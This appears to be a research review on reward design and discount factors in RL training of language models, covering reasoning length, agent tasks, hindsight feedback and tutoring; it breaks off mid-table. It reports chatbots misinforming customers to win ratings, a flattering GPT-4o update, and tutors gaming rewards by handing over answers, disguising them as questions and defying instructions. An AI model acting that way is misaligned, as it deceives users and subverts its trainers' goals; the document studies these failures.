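Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on a guessing game with several discount factors. The model had to find a number between 1 and 50 and learned after each guess whether the number was larger or smaller. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time. With lower discount factors, the model made fewer guesses and moved towards binary search. Without discounting, a slow solution earns as much reward as a fast one. Developers who use GRPO have adjusted the maximum number of turns, rather than the discount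 factor, to get efficient behaviour.

*Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) argues against using γ below 1 for language models because discounting shrinks the reward for correctness at the end of a reply, which is usually what training is supposed to improve. Gradually raising γ to 1 during training would also keep changing the scale of the rewards. The shrinking is a serious problem at 0.99 per token, which leaves almost nothing of a reward 2,000 tokens away, but a factor much closer to 1 leaves most of it.

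### Shorter reasoning at the same accuracy

Models that write out their reasoning before answering often use more tokens than they need. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, tried to cut the excess with a γ slightly below 1. Let p be a policy's probability of a correct answer and L the average length of its successful attempts. For γ near 1, its discounted return is approximately

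p × [1 − (1−γ)(L−1)]

As γ approaches 1, differences in p outweigh differences in length, so length matters only between equally accurate policies. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1. Ayoub and colleagues prove that such a policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful attempts.

A lower γ can favour a shorter but less accurate policy. In a simplified version of their example, one route always succeeds and is worth γ². Another route is one step shorter but succeeds with probability p, so it is worth pγ. The reliable route is worth more only when γ is greater than p.

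In training, Ayoub and colleagues multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for every token of reasoning. They did not count tokens in the final answer, and they did not discount a separate reward for correct formatting. When they discounted over the whole reply, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, and the model sometimes left out formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

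They trained four models with GRPO, with and without discounting. Some of the results were:

| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
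| Phi-4, Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4, OlympiadBench | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

On the 2023 AMC, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose by about ten points for both Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B, though the size of the gain is uncertain because the test set is small. The effect on length was more consistent: replies became shorter for every model on every test.

Accuracy stayed stable partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. They tried several values, kept those with training accuracy at least as high as without discounting, and picked the one with the shortest replies. The accuracy carried over to new problems, but this does not show that every γ below 1 would have preserved it. In a separate experiment with Qwen3 1.7B, lower values kept shortening the replies and could reduce accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues also limited how far the model could move from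 a recent copy of itself, because a model that changes too fast can learn to stop early and forget how to reason.

GRPO's usual formula can greatly amplify the effect of slight discounting because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all three attempts in a group are correct and contain 100, 200 and 300 reasoning tokens. With γ = 1, their rewards are equal, so their advantages are all zero. With γ = 0.9999, their rewards are about 0.990, 0.980 and 0.970, which the formula turns into advantages of about +1.2, 0 and −1.2. A γ even closer to 1 would give nearly the same advantages. When some attempts fail, length matters much less because the difference between rewards of 0 and nearly 1 dominates.

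### Discounting in longer tasks

Discounting did more harm in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which an agent completes requests such as changing one alarm and switching off the others. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes there, with up to 50 turns per attempt. Their method runs the task's automatic checks after every turn and rewards an increase in the share that pass, with an additional reward at the end if the attempt fully succeeds. They use γ = 1 by default and compared it with 0.95 per turn.

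With γ = 1, the 4-billion-parameter model completed 71.5% of tasks, the 9-billion model 78.2% and the 35-billion model 78.7%. With γ = 0.95, they completed 68.5%, 68.2% and 65.1%. Each figure is an average of three training runs. The results for γ = 0.95 varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points for the largest model, so the size of the drop is uncertain. For the smallest model, the drop was about as large as the variation between runs.

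Ma and colleagues call the cause a *length tax*. An extra turn delays all later rewards by one step, which lowers the return of every earlier turn by 1−γ times the discounted value of those rewards, or 5% of that value when γ = 0.95. The reduction is the same whether the agent spends the turn reading information it needs or repeating a pointless query.

With γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit per turn in more than 90% of the groups where every attempt succeeded, at all three model sizes. Recalculating the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1 reduced this to between 5% and 16% of groups.

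The effects on the smaller two models varied with task difficulty:

| Model and tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4B, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4B, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9B, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9B, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| 9B, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

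On easy tasks, discounting mostly removed unnecessary turns for the 4B model, which used about three fewer turns and succeeded almost as often. On hard tasks, the 9B model used seven fewer turns with discounting and succeeded half as often. The 9B model's success rate also fell by 6.6 points on easy tasks, although Ma and colleagues write that discounting barely changed success on those tasks.

Some of this loss is expected, because a quick success earns more than a slow one under a discounted objective. We can estimate how much by multiplying each success rate by 0.95 once for every turn in the average attempt. For the 9B model, this gives discounted training a slight advantage on easy tasks (0.43 to 0.41) and equal scores on medium ones (0.26 each). On hard tasks, discounted training is behind by 0.028 to 0.039, so it did worse even when scored with γ = 0.95. The estimate is rough because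 it uses an average length that includes failed attempts and leaves out rewards for partial progress. Still, it suggests that the model learned to finish early in general, even on tasks that needed more steps.

Ma and colleagues found a similar result when they applied γ = 0.95 only to groups in which every attempt had succeeded, where discounting favors the shorter attempts. The 4B model's completion rate did not fall, but the 9B model's fell from 78.2% to 73.6% and the 35B model's from 78.7% to 74.3%.

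These results are compatible with those of Ayoub and colleagues, who searched for a γ that preserved training accuracy. Ma and colleagues tested only 0.95, which reduces the value of a success 22 turns away to about a third. A factor such as 0.995 would keep about 90% of the value and might remove some waste without the same loss. The tasks also differ, since a mathematics solution can often omit a sentence of reasoning, but an agent has to open the right app and change each setting before the checks pass. Ma and colleagues also applied the discount only to the part of their algorithm that compares individual turns, not to the part that compares whole attempts, so the model was trained towards two slightly different goals.

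### Discounting over a few turns

When an episode has only a few turns, the choice of γ per turn seems to matter less. In *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, Ding, Le and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems in at most three turns of writing code, running it and revising its work. Their algorithm, GTPO, gives each turn its own reward and discounts later rewards per turn. It also gives failed attempts partial credit if their code resembles that of successful ones.

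The average score on two mathematics tests was 45.4 with γ = 0.5, 45.1 with γ = 0.7, 46.9 with γ = 0.9 and 46.2 with γ = 1. Ding and colleagues conclude that 0.9 best balances immediate and distant rewards. But the scores listed for γ = 1 are identical, on both tests, to those of a version with neither discounting nor partial credit, so the γ = 0.9 version may differ from it in both respects. Without partial credit, adding discounting lowered the average from 46.2 to 45.3. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that discounting helped by itself. A large effect would be surprising, because at γ = 0.9 a reward two turns away keeps 81% of its value.

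Discounting can also limit how much information an agent collects before it acts. *Learning to Explore* (2026) presents a training method that rewards useful exploration and tests values of γ from 0.5 to 1. The average number of steps rose with γ in every environment. Low values removed most of the reward for exploring, while values near 1 led agents to explore too much and take far longer. A γ below 1 was useful here because the method's own reward encouraged agents to keep exploring.

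### Extending the return beyond one attempt

Researchers can also count rewards from later episodes toward earlier ones. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) does this with a method called LaMer, in which an agent tries the same task several times and carries over what it has learned. A separate discount factor sets how much the rewards of later attempts count toward earlier ones, so the agent can benefit from a failed first attempt that reveals how the task works.

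The best value of this factor depended on the environment. A value of about 0.6 gave the highest rate of success within three attempts on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and on WebShop. At 0.6, success on the third attempt adds 0.36 to the return of the first. In ordinary training, which treats episodes separately, that success would add nothing, even with γ = 1.

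## Does training on immediate satisfaction make later outcomes worse?

Training on immediate satisfaction can make later outcomes worse, and the clearest evidence comes from chatbots that help people choose a product. The customer rates the advice when the conversation ends and only later finds out whether the product was right. Standard RLHF uses nothing that happens after that rating, so a chatbot can get as much reward for a false promise as for good advice.

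*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares standard RLHF with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In the hindsight method, a language model simulates what happens after the conversation, and the evaluator sees this simulated outcome before giving feedback.

### Foresight and hindsight

Liang and colleagues divide time into a conversation, which ends at step k, and a later phase in which the user acts on the advice. They define the user's utility as the discounted sum of rewards in the later phase:

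U = γᵏrₖ + γᵏ⁺¹rₖ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁺ᴺrₖ₊ɴ

The user takes the actions in this phase, such as buying a television or sitting a test. The rewards depend on the user's preferences, which the chatbot doesn't know at the start. The discount factor here is not a training setting but a description of how much later consequences matter to the user.

A user who gives a rating at step k has to predict the utility U. The *foresight value* is the expected utility given what the user believes after the conversation. The *hindsight value* is the expected utility given a separate prediction of the outcome, made independently of what the chatbot wrote.

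Suppose a television is worth 1 to a customer if it has a certain feature and −1 if it doesn't. The television lacks the feature, but the chatbot has convinced the customer that there is a 95% chance the feature is included. The foresight value is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, although the purchase will be worth −1. Training on foresight rewards the chatbot for making the customer even more confident. If the customer instead gives the rating after unpacking the television, the chatbot gets no reward for creating false confidence.

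The simulation has to stop somewhere, and Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error this causes. If it covers N steps after the conversation, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1−γ)

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 for N = 0, which corresponds to standard RLHF. It falls to 3.1 for N = 10 and 0.05 for N = 50. With γ = 0.99, it is still about 60 after 50 steps, so a user who cares about distant consequences needs a much longer simulation. The formula covers only the error from stopping too early. It assumes that the simulated steps themselves are accurate.

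### Shopping, restaurants and courses

In the shopping experiments, a simulated customer chose among three versions of a product, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot had the full list of features, but the customer could learn about them only by asking. The customer had one requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some cases also wanted the lowest price.

Buying nothing had a utility of 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement had a utility of −1. Otherwise, utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. In one example, two televisions had the required 8K resolution. Buying the $1,438 one had a utility of 1, and buying the $1,860 one had a utility of 0.77. A third television cost $1,010, and its resolution was unspecified. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback described the third television as 8K, and the customer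 bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 one.

A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the outcomes. The customer visited two stores and chose the one whose chatbot gave better service, either right after the conversations or after learning what it had bought. Under *partial hindsight*, the customer learned only about the chosen product. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training in each setting. They trained the chatbots with PPO and with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which uses the comparisons without a separate reward model.

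For Llama-2-7B, the results were as follows, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Algorithm and feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. PPO produced slightly higher satisfaction than DPO but a significantly worse outcome for the customer.

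Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama-3-8B in two other settings, recommending restaurants and recommending online courses. Training on immediate feedback about shopping also lowered the model's score on HaluEval, a test of whether a model can recognise made-up information. Its question-answering score fell from 0.57 to 0.50, but was 0.58 after training with hindsight.

These experiments varied the reward by changing only what the evaluator knew when giving feedback. The algorithms were the same for both kinds of feedback, and the chatbot's episode still ended with the conversation. The discount factor can't explain the difference either, because the utility of a purchase was a single number with no later rewards to discount.

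### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to test two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other trained with partial hindsight. Each participant received one of ten shopping scenarios and talked to one of the two chatbots. They could ask about the required feature and the price, and the chatbot gave answers that the researchers had generated in advance.

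Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and Liang and colleagues counted a return as regret.

| | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

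With about 100 people per chatbot, the difference of 0.05 between the immediate ratings could easily be due to chance. A company that looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. Yet people who used the RLHF version did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. People who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to make better purchases with the RLHS version, but there was no significant relationship between the two with the RLHF version.

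The delay in this study was very short. Half the participants finished everything in less than five minutes, and they didn't spend their own money or use the product. People in the study only learned a fact a few minutes late, so we can't infer from the results how well the method would work for consequences that take weeks to develop.

### What a simulated outcome can miss

Simulated outcomes don't have to be perfect to help. When Liang and colleagues used the small chatbot model itself to simulate outcomes, utility after PPO training was 0.12, versus 0.18 with the larger simulator. They argue that simulation errors do little harm as long as they don't depend on what the chatbot wrote, because the chatbot then can't increase its reward by causing them.

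A consistent error in the simulator could still teach the wrong behaviour. If a simulator wrongly predicted that students who were given the answer would do as well on the next test as students who worked it out, a tutor trained on its predictions would learn to give answers, even though every rating came after a simulated test. The simulator in the shopping task could check a product against a list of features, but there is no such list for what a student will remember next week.

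With partial hindsight, the customer also learns nothing about the products they didn't buy. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained with hindsight described the $950 model as the only suitable choice, and the customer bought it. It met the requirement, so the customer had no reason to complain, but its utility was only 0.81. With *oracle hindsight*, which reveals the facts about all three products, the customer would have known about the cheaper one.

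The simulated customer's judgments seem realistic, though the evidence is limited. Liang and colleagues showed each of ten training scenarios to 30 people. The simulated customer preferred the same store as the majority in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios can't establish how it would judge more complicated advice, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that multi-stage processes may need a more elaborate simulation.

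### Pleasing the user or completing the task

The RLHF shopping chatbots pleased customers by misinforming them about products. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested training on immediate satisfaction in a different kind of conversation, where a user wants to find and book something such as a restaurant. They first trained their system, LUSTER, to imitate human operators, then trained it further with one or both of two rewards.

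The short-term reward was the simulated user's emotion right after a reply, scored 1 if positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. The system generated several possible replies to the same message, and training favoured those that produced a better emotion than the others. Each episode ended with the reply. The long-term reward depended on whether the user had achieved their goal by the end of the conversation, and how efficiently. Each episode here was a whole conversation, and the system learned value estimates with the step-by-step Bellman update.

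Feng and colleagues tested each version on 3,000 simulated conversations. Sentiment in the table is the user's average emotion over the conversation.

| Training after imitation | Llama-3.2-3B: success | Llama-3.2-3B: sentiment | Phi-3.5-mini: success | Phi-3.5-mini: sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 0.342 | 47.5% | 0.310 |
| Emotion only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 49.8% | 0.345 |
| Success only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 50.8% | 0.324 |
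| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 51.2% | 0.316 |

Llama trained on emotion alone produced the happiest users but completed fewer tasks. The rate at which its replies left out or invented details also rose, from 1.50% to 2.19%. For Phi, the same reward raised both user sentiment and task success. Feng and colleagues suggest that training on emotion alone is less stable and that different models exploit the reward in different ways. Immediate satisfaction therefore doesn't always conflict with task success, but it is an unreliable substitute for it.

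The success reward helped both models, but the experiment can't show exactly why, because that reward measured something different from the emotion reward and also used a longer episode. Feng and colleagues did not compare discount factors.

They also tested LUSTER, with both rewards, on people recruited online. About 91% of users said it gave them everything they needed, compared with 88% for a version without emotion modelling or reinforcement learning. Average user sentiment was 4.22 out of 5 for LUSTER and 4.05 for the simpler version. These differences were too small to be conclusive. LUSTER asked for clarification in 73% of conversations, and the simpler version did so in 53%. Clarifying questions delay the answer, but LUSTER's users were at least as satisfied at the end. No human users tested the version trained on emotion alone, so the conflict between sentiment and success appears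 only with simulated users.

### How users' judgments change over time

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it also changed several other things, so it isn't a controlled test of that reward. OpenAI later committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good.

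Waiting to collect people's ratings of a reply helps only if their judgments change over time. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how judgments change in everyday use. For two weeks, eight people used a browser extension that asked them to rate conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on topics such as homework, shopping and travel. The extension asked for a new rating when they later opened an email on the same topic that shared enough words with the conversation.

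The extension recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Most changes were for the worse:

| Rating | Rose | Fell | Average change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

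Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and one such result among five is weak evidence. With only eight participants, a few people could also strongly influence the averages.

In interviews, participants explained why their judgments had changed. One had confidently repeated ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues, and one of them pointed out that the policy no longer existed. Another followed a recipe that had looked useful, but needed YouTube to understand it and ended up with less food than expected. But one participant who had discussed a school project with a chatbot rated its answer as more accurate and relevant after reading several papers.

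The study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues suggests that a later rating can contain information that an immediate one lacks. But they did not train a model, so they did not vary the reward, the discount factor or the episode. The email was only a sign that the user might have acted on the advice, and being asked twice may have made people more critical. A later rating is also still an opinion. About 69% of the recorded conversations were about homework, and students can misjudge how much they have learned.

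### Crediting a reply with later turns

A developer can also reward a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates how the conversation might continue after a reply, and a reward function scores the whole conversation against the user's goal. Training uses this score, called the *multiturn-aware reward*, as the reward for the original reply. A question such as "Which part confuses you?" may have little value by itself, but it can score highly if the user then reaches the goal more easily. Giving a reply credit for later turns would otherwise require a longer episode.

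Zhang, Sun and colleagues (*MICA*, 2026) trained models for conversations with people in emotional distress, where a reply may take several turns to have an effect. A simulated user starts with unmet needs for three kinds of empathy, which the system represents as a point in three-dimensional space. After every reply, a judge model updates the point. The reward is how much the reply reduces the point's distance from the origin, where all the needs are met. If the distance falls from 20 to 17, the reward is 3.

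Without discounting, the sum of these rewards from any turn onward equals the distance before that turn minus the distance at the end. Zhang and colleagues use γ = 0.95 per turn, so progress ten turns later counts about 60% as much as progress now.

MICA combines this return with the immediate reward. Attempts at the same conversation soon diverge because each reply changes what the user writes next, so MICA can rarely compare different replies to the same message. Instead, it compares each return with the returns at the same turn number in other attempts, and each immediate reward with those from all turns of all the attempts. It then averages the two results to get the final advantage.

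Zhang and colleagues compared MICA with three other ways to use the same rewards. GRPO and one version of a related algorithm, REINFORCE++, gave every turn credit for the whole conversation's total. The other version of REINFORCE++ gave each turn credit only for its own immediate reward. The test, EMPA, had 30 cases, each with a simulated user and up to 45 turns. The average scores were:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | REINFORCE++, whole conversation | REINFORCE++, immediate | MICA |
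|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 31.7 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 74.2 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

MICA scored highest for every model, but training on immediate rewards alone always came second, ahead of both methods that gave credit for the entire conversation. It could beat them while ignoring later effects because the immediate reward measured progress towards the final goal. That reward also showed which turns had helped, which a single total can't do. Myopic training on a good measure of progress can therefore work better than long-term training with poor credit assignment.

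Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing the discount factor when they varied the weights on the two parts of MICA. Training with all the weight on immediate rewards ignores rewards from later turns, as with γ = 0, while training with all the weight on returns uses γ = 0.95. This doesn't isolate the effect of the discount factor, because the two parts also compare rewards in different ways.

In five trials each, the version of Qwen2.5-7B with only immediate rewards passed an average of 8.0 of the 30 cases, compared with 9.0 for the equal mixture and 8.4 for the version with only returns. The results for immediate rewards varied far more, with a standard deviation of 2.55 cases, compared with 0.71 for the mixture and 0.55 for returns. The small differences between the averages could easily be due to chance, but counting later rewards seems to have made the results more consistent.

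The mixture also scored highest in a separate comparison of the three versions on EMPA. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 58.2, compared with 54.5 for returns alone and 50.8 for immediate rewards alone. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 41.5, but immediate rewards alone (38.5) did better than returns alone (36.1). Looking further ahead therefore helped both models only when training also kept the immediate rewards.

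Other models played the user and the judge throughout, so MICA's results don't show that a distressed person would feel better the next day. Replacing the training judge with either of two other models changed the average EMPA score by only 2.7 points at most. This makes it less likely that MICA exploited one model's peculiarities, but all three judges could misjudge support in the same way.

### Later engagement and later benefit

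MICA's test conversations averaged about 27 turns after training on only immediate rewards and about 32 after training on only returns. Zhang and colleagues consider the longer conversations desirable because emotional support often takes time, but they could also mean that users need more turns to get the same help.

Recommendation systems have a similar problem. In 2019, Eugene Ie and colleagues at Google tested SlateQ, a method for choosing sets of recommendations, on live YouTube traffic. They compared a system that ranked videos by immediate engagement with one that also estimated each recommendation's contribution to later engagement. The second system, which in effect raised the discount factor from 0 to a positive value, increased engagement.

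The experiment showed that long-run value estimates can work with real users on a very large service. But people can watch more videos without being better off. Similarly, a tutor rewarded for how often students return could earn a high reward by leaving them unable to solve problems alone.

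## Do tutors trained on later learning stop giving away answers?

In experiments with simulated students, rewarding tutors for what students could do after the lesson did not by itself stop *solution handover*, which means giving the student the answer outright or leaving only a trivial step. Tutors should gain less from handover under this kind of reward, but one version made it far more common. Tutors gave away fewer solutions mainly when training also penalised them for doing so.

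### Rewarding the student's next answer

The smallest step beyond rewarding a tutor for immediate satisfaction is to reward it for the student's next answer. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*. They used MathDial, a collection of school mathematics conversations in which paid workers played the tutors and GPT-3.5 played the students.

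At each point in a conversation, they collected four possible tutor replies, one from the human tutor and three from language models. A model called LLMKT predicted the probability y that the student would then answer correctly. Given one correct and one incorrect student answer, LLMKT assigns the higher probability to the correct one 76% of the time. GPT-4o also scored each reply against a rubric that covered accuracy, useful hints and withholding the final answer. The two scores were combined as

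s = λy + (1−λ)r

where r is the rubric score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This λ is only a weight and has nothing to do with the λ in PPO. Scarlatos and colleagues set it to 0.5 and used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the reply with the higher score.

| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct answer | Rubric score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitating GPT-4o | 0.47 | 8.93 |
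| Llama 3.1 8B, after DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 |

The trained model withheld the final answer in 99% of its replies, but so did the version that only imitated GPT-4o. The model therefore rarely gave away answers even before training took the student's next answer into account.

The trained model raised the predicted chance of a correct answer mainly by setting easier tasks. In one conversation, a student had to work out the profit on strawberries bought at $50 a dozen and sold at $30 per half dozen. GPT-4o calculated the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total, and LLMKT predicted a 0.59 chance that the student would answer correctly. The trained model asked for $50 divided by 2, and LLMKT predicted a 0.84 chance.

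An easier step can be good teaching, and Scarlatos and colleagues found that most of the model's tasks required more than simple arithmetic. But the student's next answer can't show whether the student learned something or the tutor only made the question easier. The rubric had to discourage oversimplified questions, and rubric scores generally fell as λ gave more weight to the student's answer.

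Two university students judged 50 sets of replies, but no students used the tutor. On average, the judges ranked the trained model's replies as the most likely to lead to a correct answer. Their rankings hardly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.06 (0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement).

### Rewarding success on the same problem

Training on longer episodes lets a tutor's early hints get credit for what the student can do at the end. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor called TutorRL on whole conversations of up to 16 turns. The tutor was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, played the student. They used math problems that the student model solved between 1% and 60% of the time without help.

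After the conversation, the student attempted the same problem several times with the whole conversation still in view. The tutor's reward was the share of correct attempts, minus a penalty λ if any of several language-model judges flagged the conversation for giving away the answer or for unhelpful tutoring. Training used GRPO without discounting.

Even with γ = 1, this reward favours telling, because a student can copy the solution from the conversation. Suppose students solve the problem 90% of the time after being told the answer and 60% of the time after hints. Without a penalty, telling earns 0.3 more. If the judges catch the tutor every time it tells and never object to good hints, hints earn more once λ is above 0.3. If they catch it only half the time, λ has to be above 0.6. The right penalty therefore depends on the student, the problems and the judges.

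Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues measured the trade-off on 500 new problems:

| Training | Increase in solve rate (percentage points) | Solution handover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Training on success alone tripled the rate at which the tutor gave away answers. Adding a penalty of λ = 1.5 reduced that rate to 5.4%, but the solve rate rose by 15 points less than without the penalty. We can't tell how much of that difference is lost learning, because a copied answer counts as a success. The tutor with λ = 1.25 gave away fewer answers and raised the solve rate more than the one with λ = 1, which suggests that chance differences between training runs matter.

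Tutors with a low penalty also gave answers away in less obvious ways, such as asking "2+3=?" when that was all that remained of the problem. They did this even when instructed not to.

A tutor that rarely gives away answers doesn't necessarily teach well either. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues removed the student's success from the reward and kept only the judges, the share of solutions given away fell to 3.4%, but the solve rate rose by only 7.6 points, less than with the untrained tutor. LearnLM 2.0, a Google model specialised for teaching, gave away 0.9% of solutions and raised the solve rate by 4.3 points.

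### Testing the student on a new problem

If the test uses a different problem from the lesson, a copied answer should be useless. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) built a training method called EDUARDO around such a test. They used 8,671 pairs of problems, each with one problem for the lesson and a variant for the test. In one pair, the student finds the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 in the lesson and of 34,034 in the test. The same steps solve both problems, but the answers are 53 and 50.

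Training on one pair works as follows:

1. *Pre-test.* The student, again Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempts the variant 16 times without any tutoring. The share of correct attempts is p_pre.
2. *Dialogue.* The tutor and the student discuss the original problem for up to 22 turns. The tutor doesn't receive the solution and has to work it out itself.
3. *Post-test.* The student attempts the variant another 16 times, and the share of correct attempts is p_post. It can see what it wrote during the dialogue, but the word "(hidden)" replaces each of the tutor's messages.
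4. *Learning gain.* If the student improved, the gain is (p_post − p_pre)/(1 − p_pre), the share of the possible improvement that it achieved. Otherwise, the gain is p_post − p_pre.
5. *Conditions.* A judge model checks that the tutor made no factual errors and that it didn't hand over the solution. If the dialogue fails either condition, the reward is −0.2, whatever the student learned.

For example, a student who goes from 4 to 10 correct attempts out of 16 has a gain of (0.625 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.5. A student who goes from 8 to 12 also has a gain of 0.5, because each made half of the possible improvement.

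A dialogue fails the handover condition if the tutor states the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or lays out the whole solution and leaves the student only arithmetic. It still fails if the tutor phrases any of this as a question.

The reward also includes a factor that reduces positive gains when the tutor's turns are too long, which Macina and colleagues write as γ_eff. The limits are 150 visible tokens and 512 tokens of hidden reasoning per turn. For example, if every visible message has 300 tokens, the factor halves the reward. γ_eff depends on how long the turns are, not on how many pass before the test, so it is not a discount factor despite its symbol. All of the reward comes at the end, with no discount for delay.

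### What happened without the two conditions

Macina and colleagues trained several versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, each leaving out one part of the method. A different judge model then measured handover on 494 new problems. Ratings of the tutoring range from 1 to 5.

| Version | Learning gain | Solution handover | Tutoring rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 3.66 |
| Without the two conditions | 0.23 | 61% | 2.80 |
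| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 3.18 |
| Without a new problem | 0.23 | 47% | 2.72 |

Without the two conditions, the tutor gave away solutions twice as often, but the learning gain hardly changed. The reward still came from a later test on a new problem, which the student took without seeing the tutor's words. Even so, the tutor gave away most solutions, although its instructions told it never to state the final answer before the student had reached it.

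According to Macina and colleagues, the simulated student gained about 0.24 whether it worked out the solution or copied it. This is possible because the student can see its own earlier messages during the test, but not the tutor's, so it can still use any explanation it repeated from the tutor. During development, some tutors learned to exploit this by giving the answer and asking the student to repeat it.

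If telling and teaching both earn 0.24, training doesn't favour either, and raising γ can't change that. Lowering γ might favour telling, because dialogues without the two conditions were shorter, averaging 6.4 tutor turns compared with 8.2 for the full method. With the conditions in place, telling earns −0.2 if the judge notices it, which is 0.44 less than teaching.

Macina and colleagues removed the two conditions together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. The handover condition is the obvious candidate, but the judge for factual errors also rejected dialogues in which the tutor dictated sentences for the student to repeat.

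They also trained each version only once, at one size. The 95% intervals for handover were 27–35% for the full method and 57–65% without the conditions. These intervals cover variation between test problems but not between training runs, and TutorRL's uneven results suggest that runs can vary a lot.

The 13% for the version without hidden words is misleading because 27% of the tutor's turns in that version reached the student empty, and an empty message can't give away an answer. Those turns were empty because the tutor's private reasoning had used up the space.

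### Larger models and other students

Even the full method did not always reduce handover:

| Model | Handover before training | Handover after training | Gain before | Gain after |
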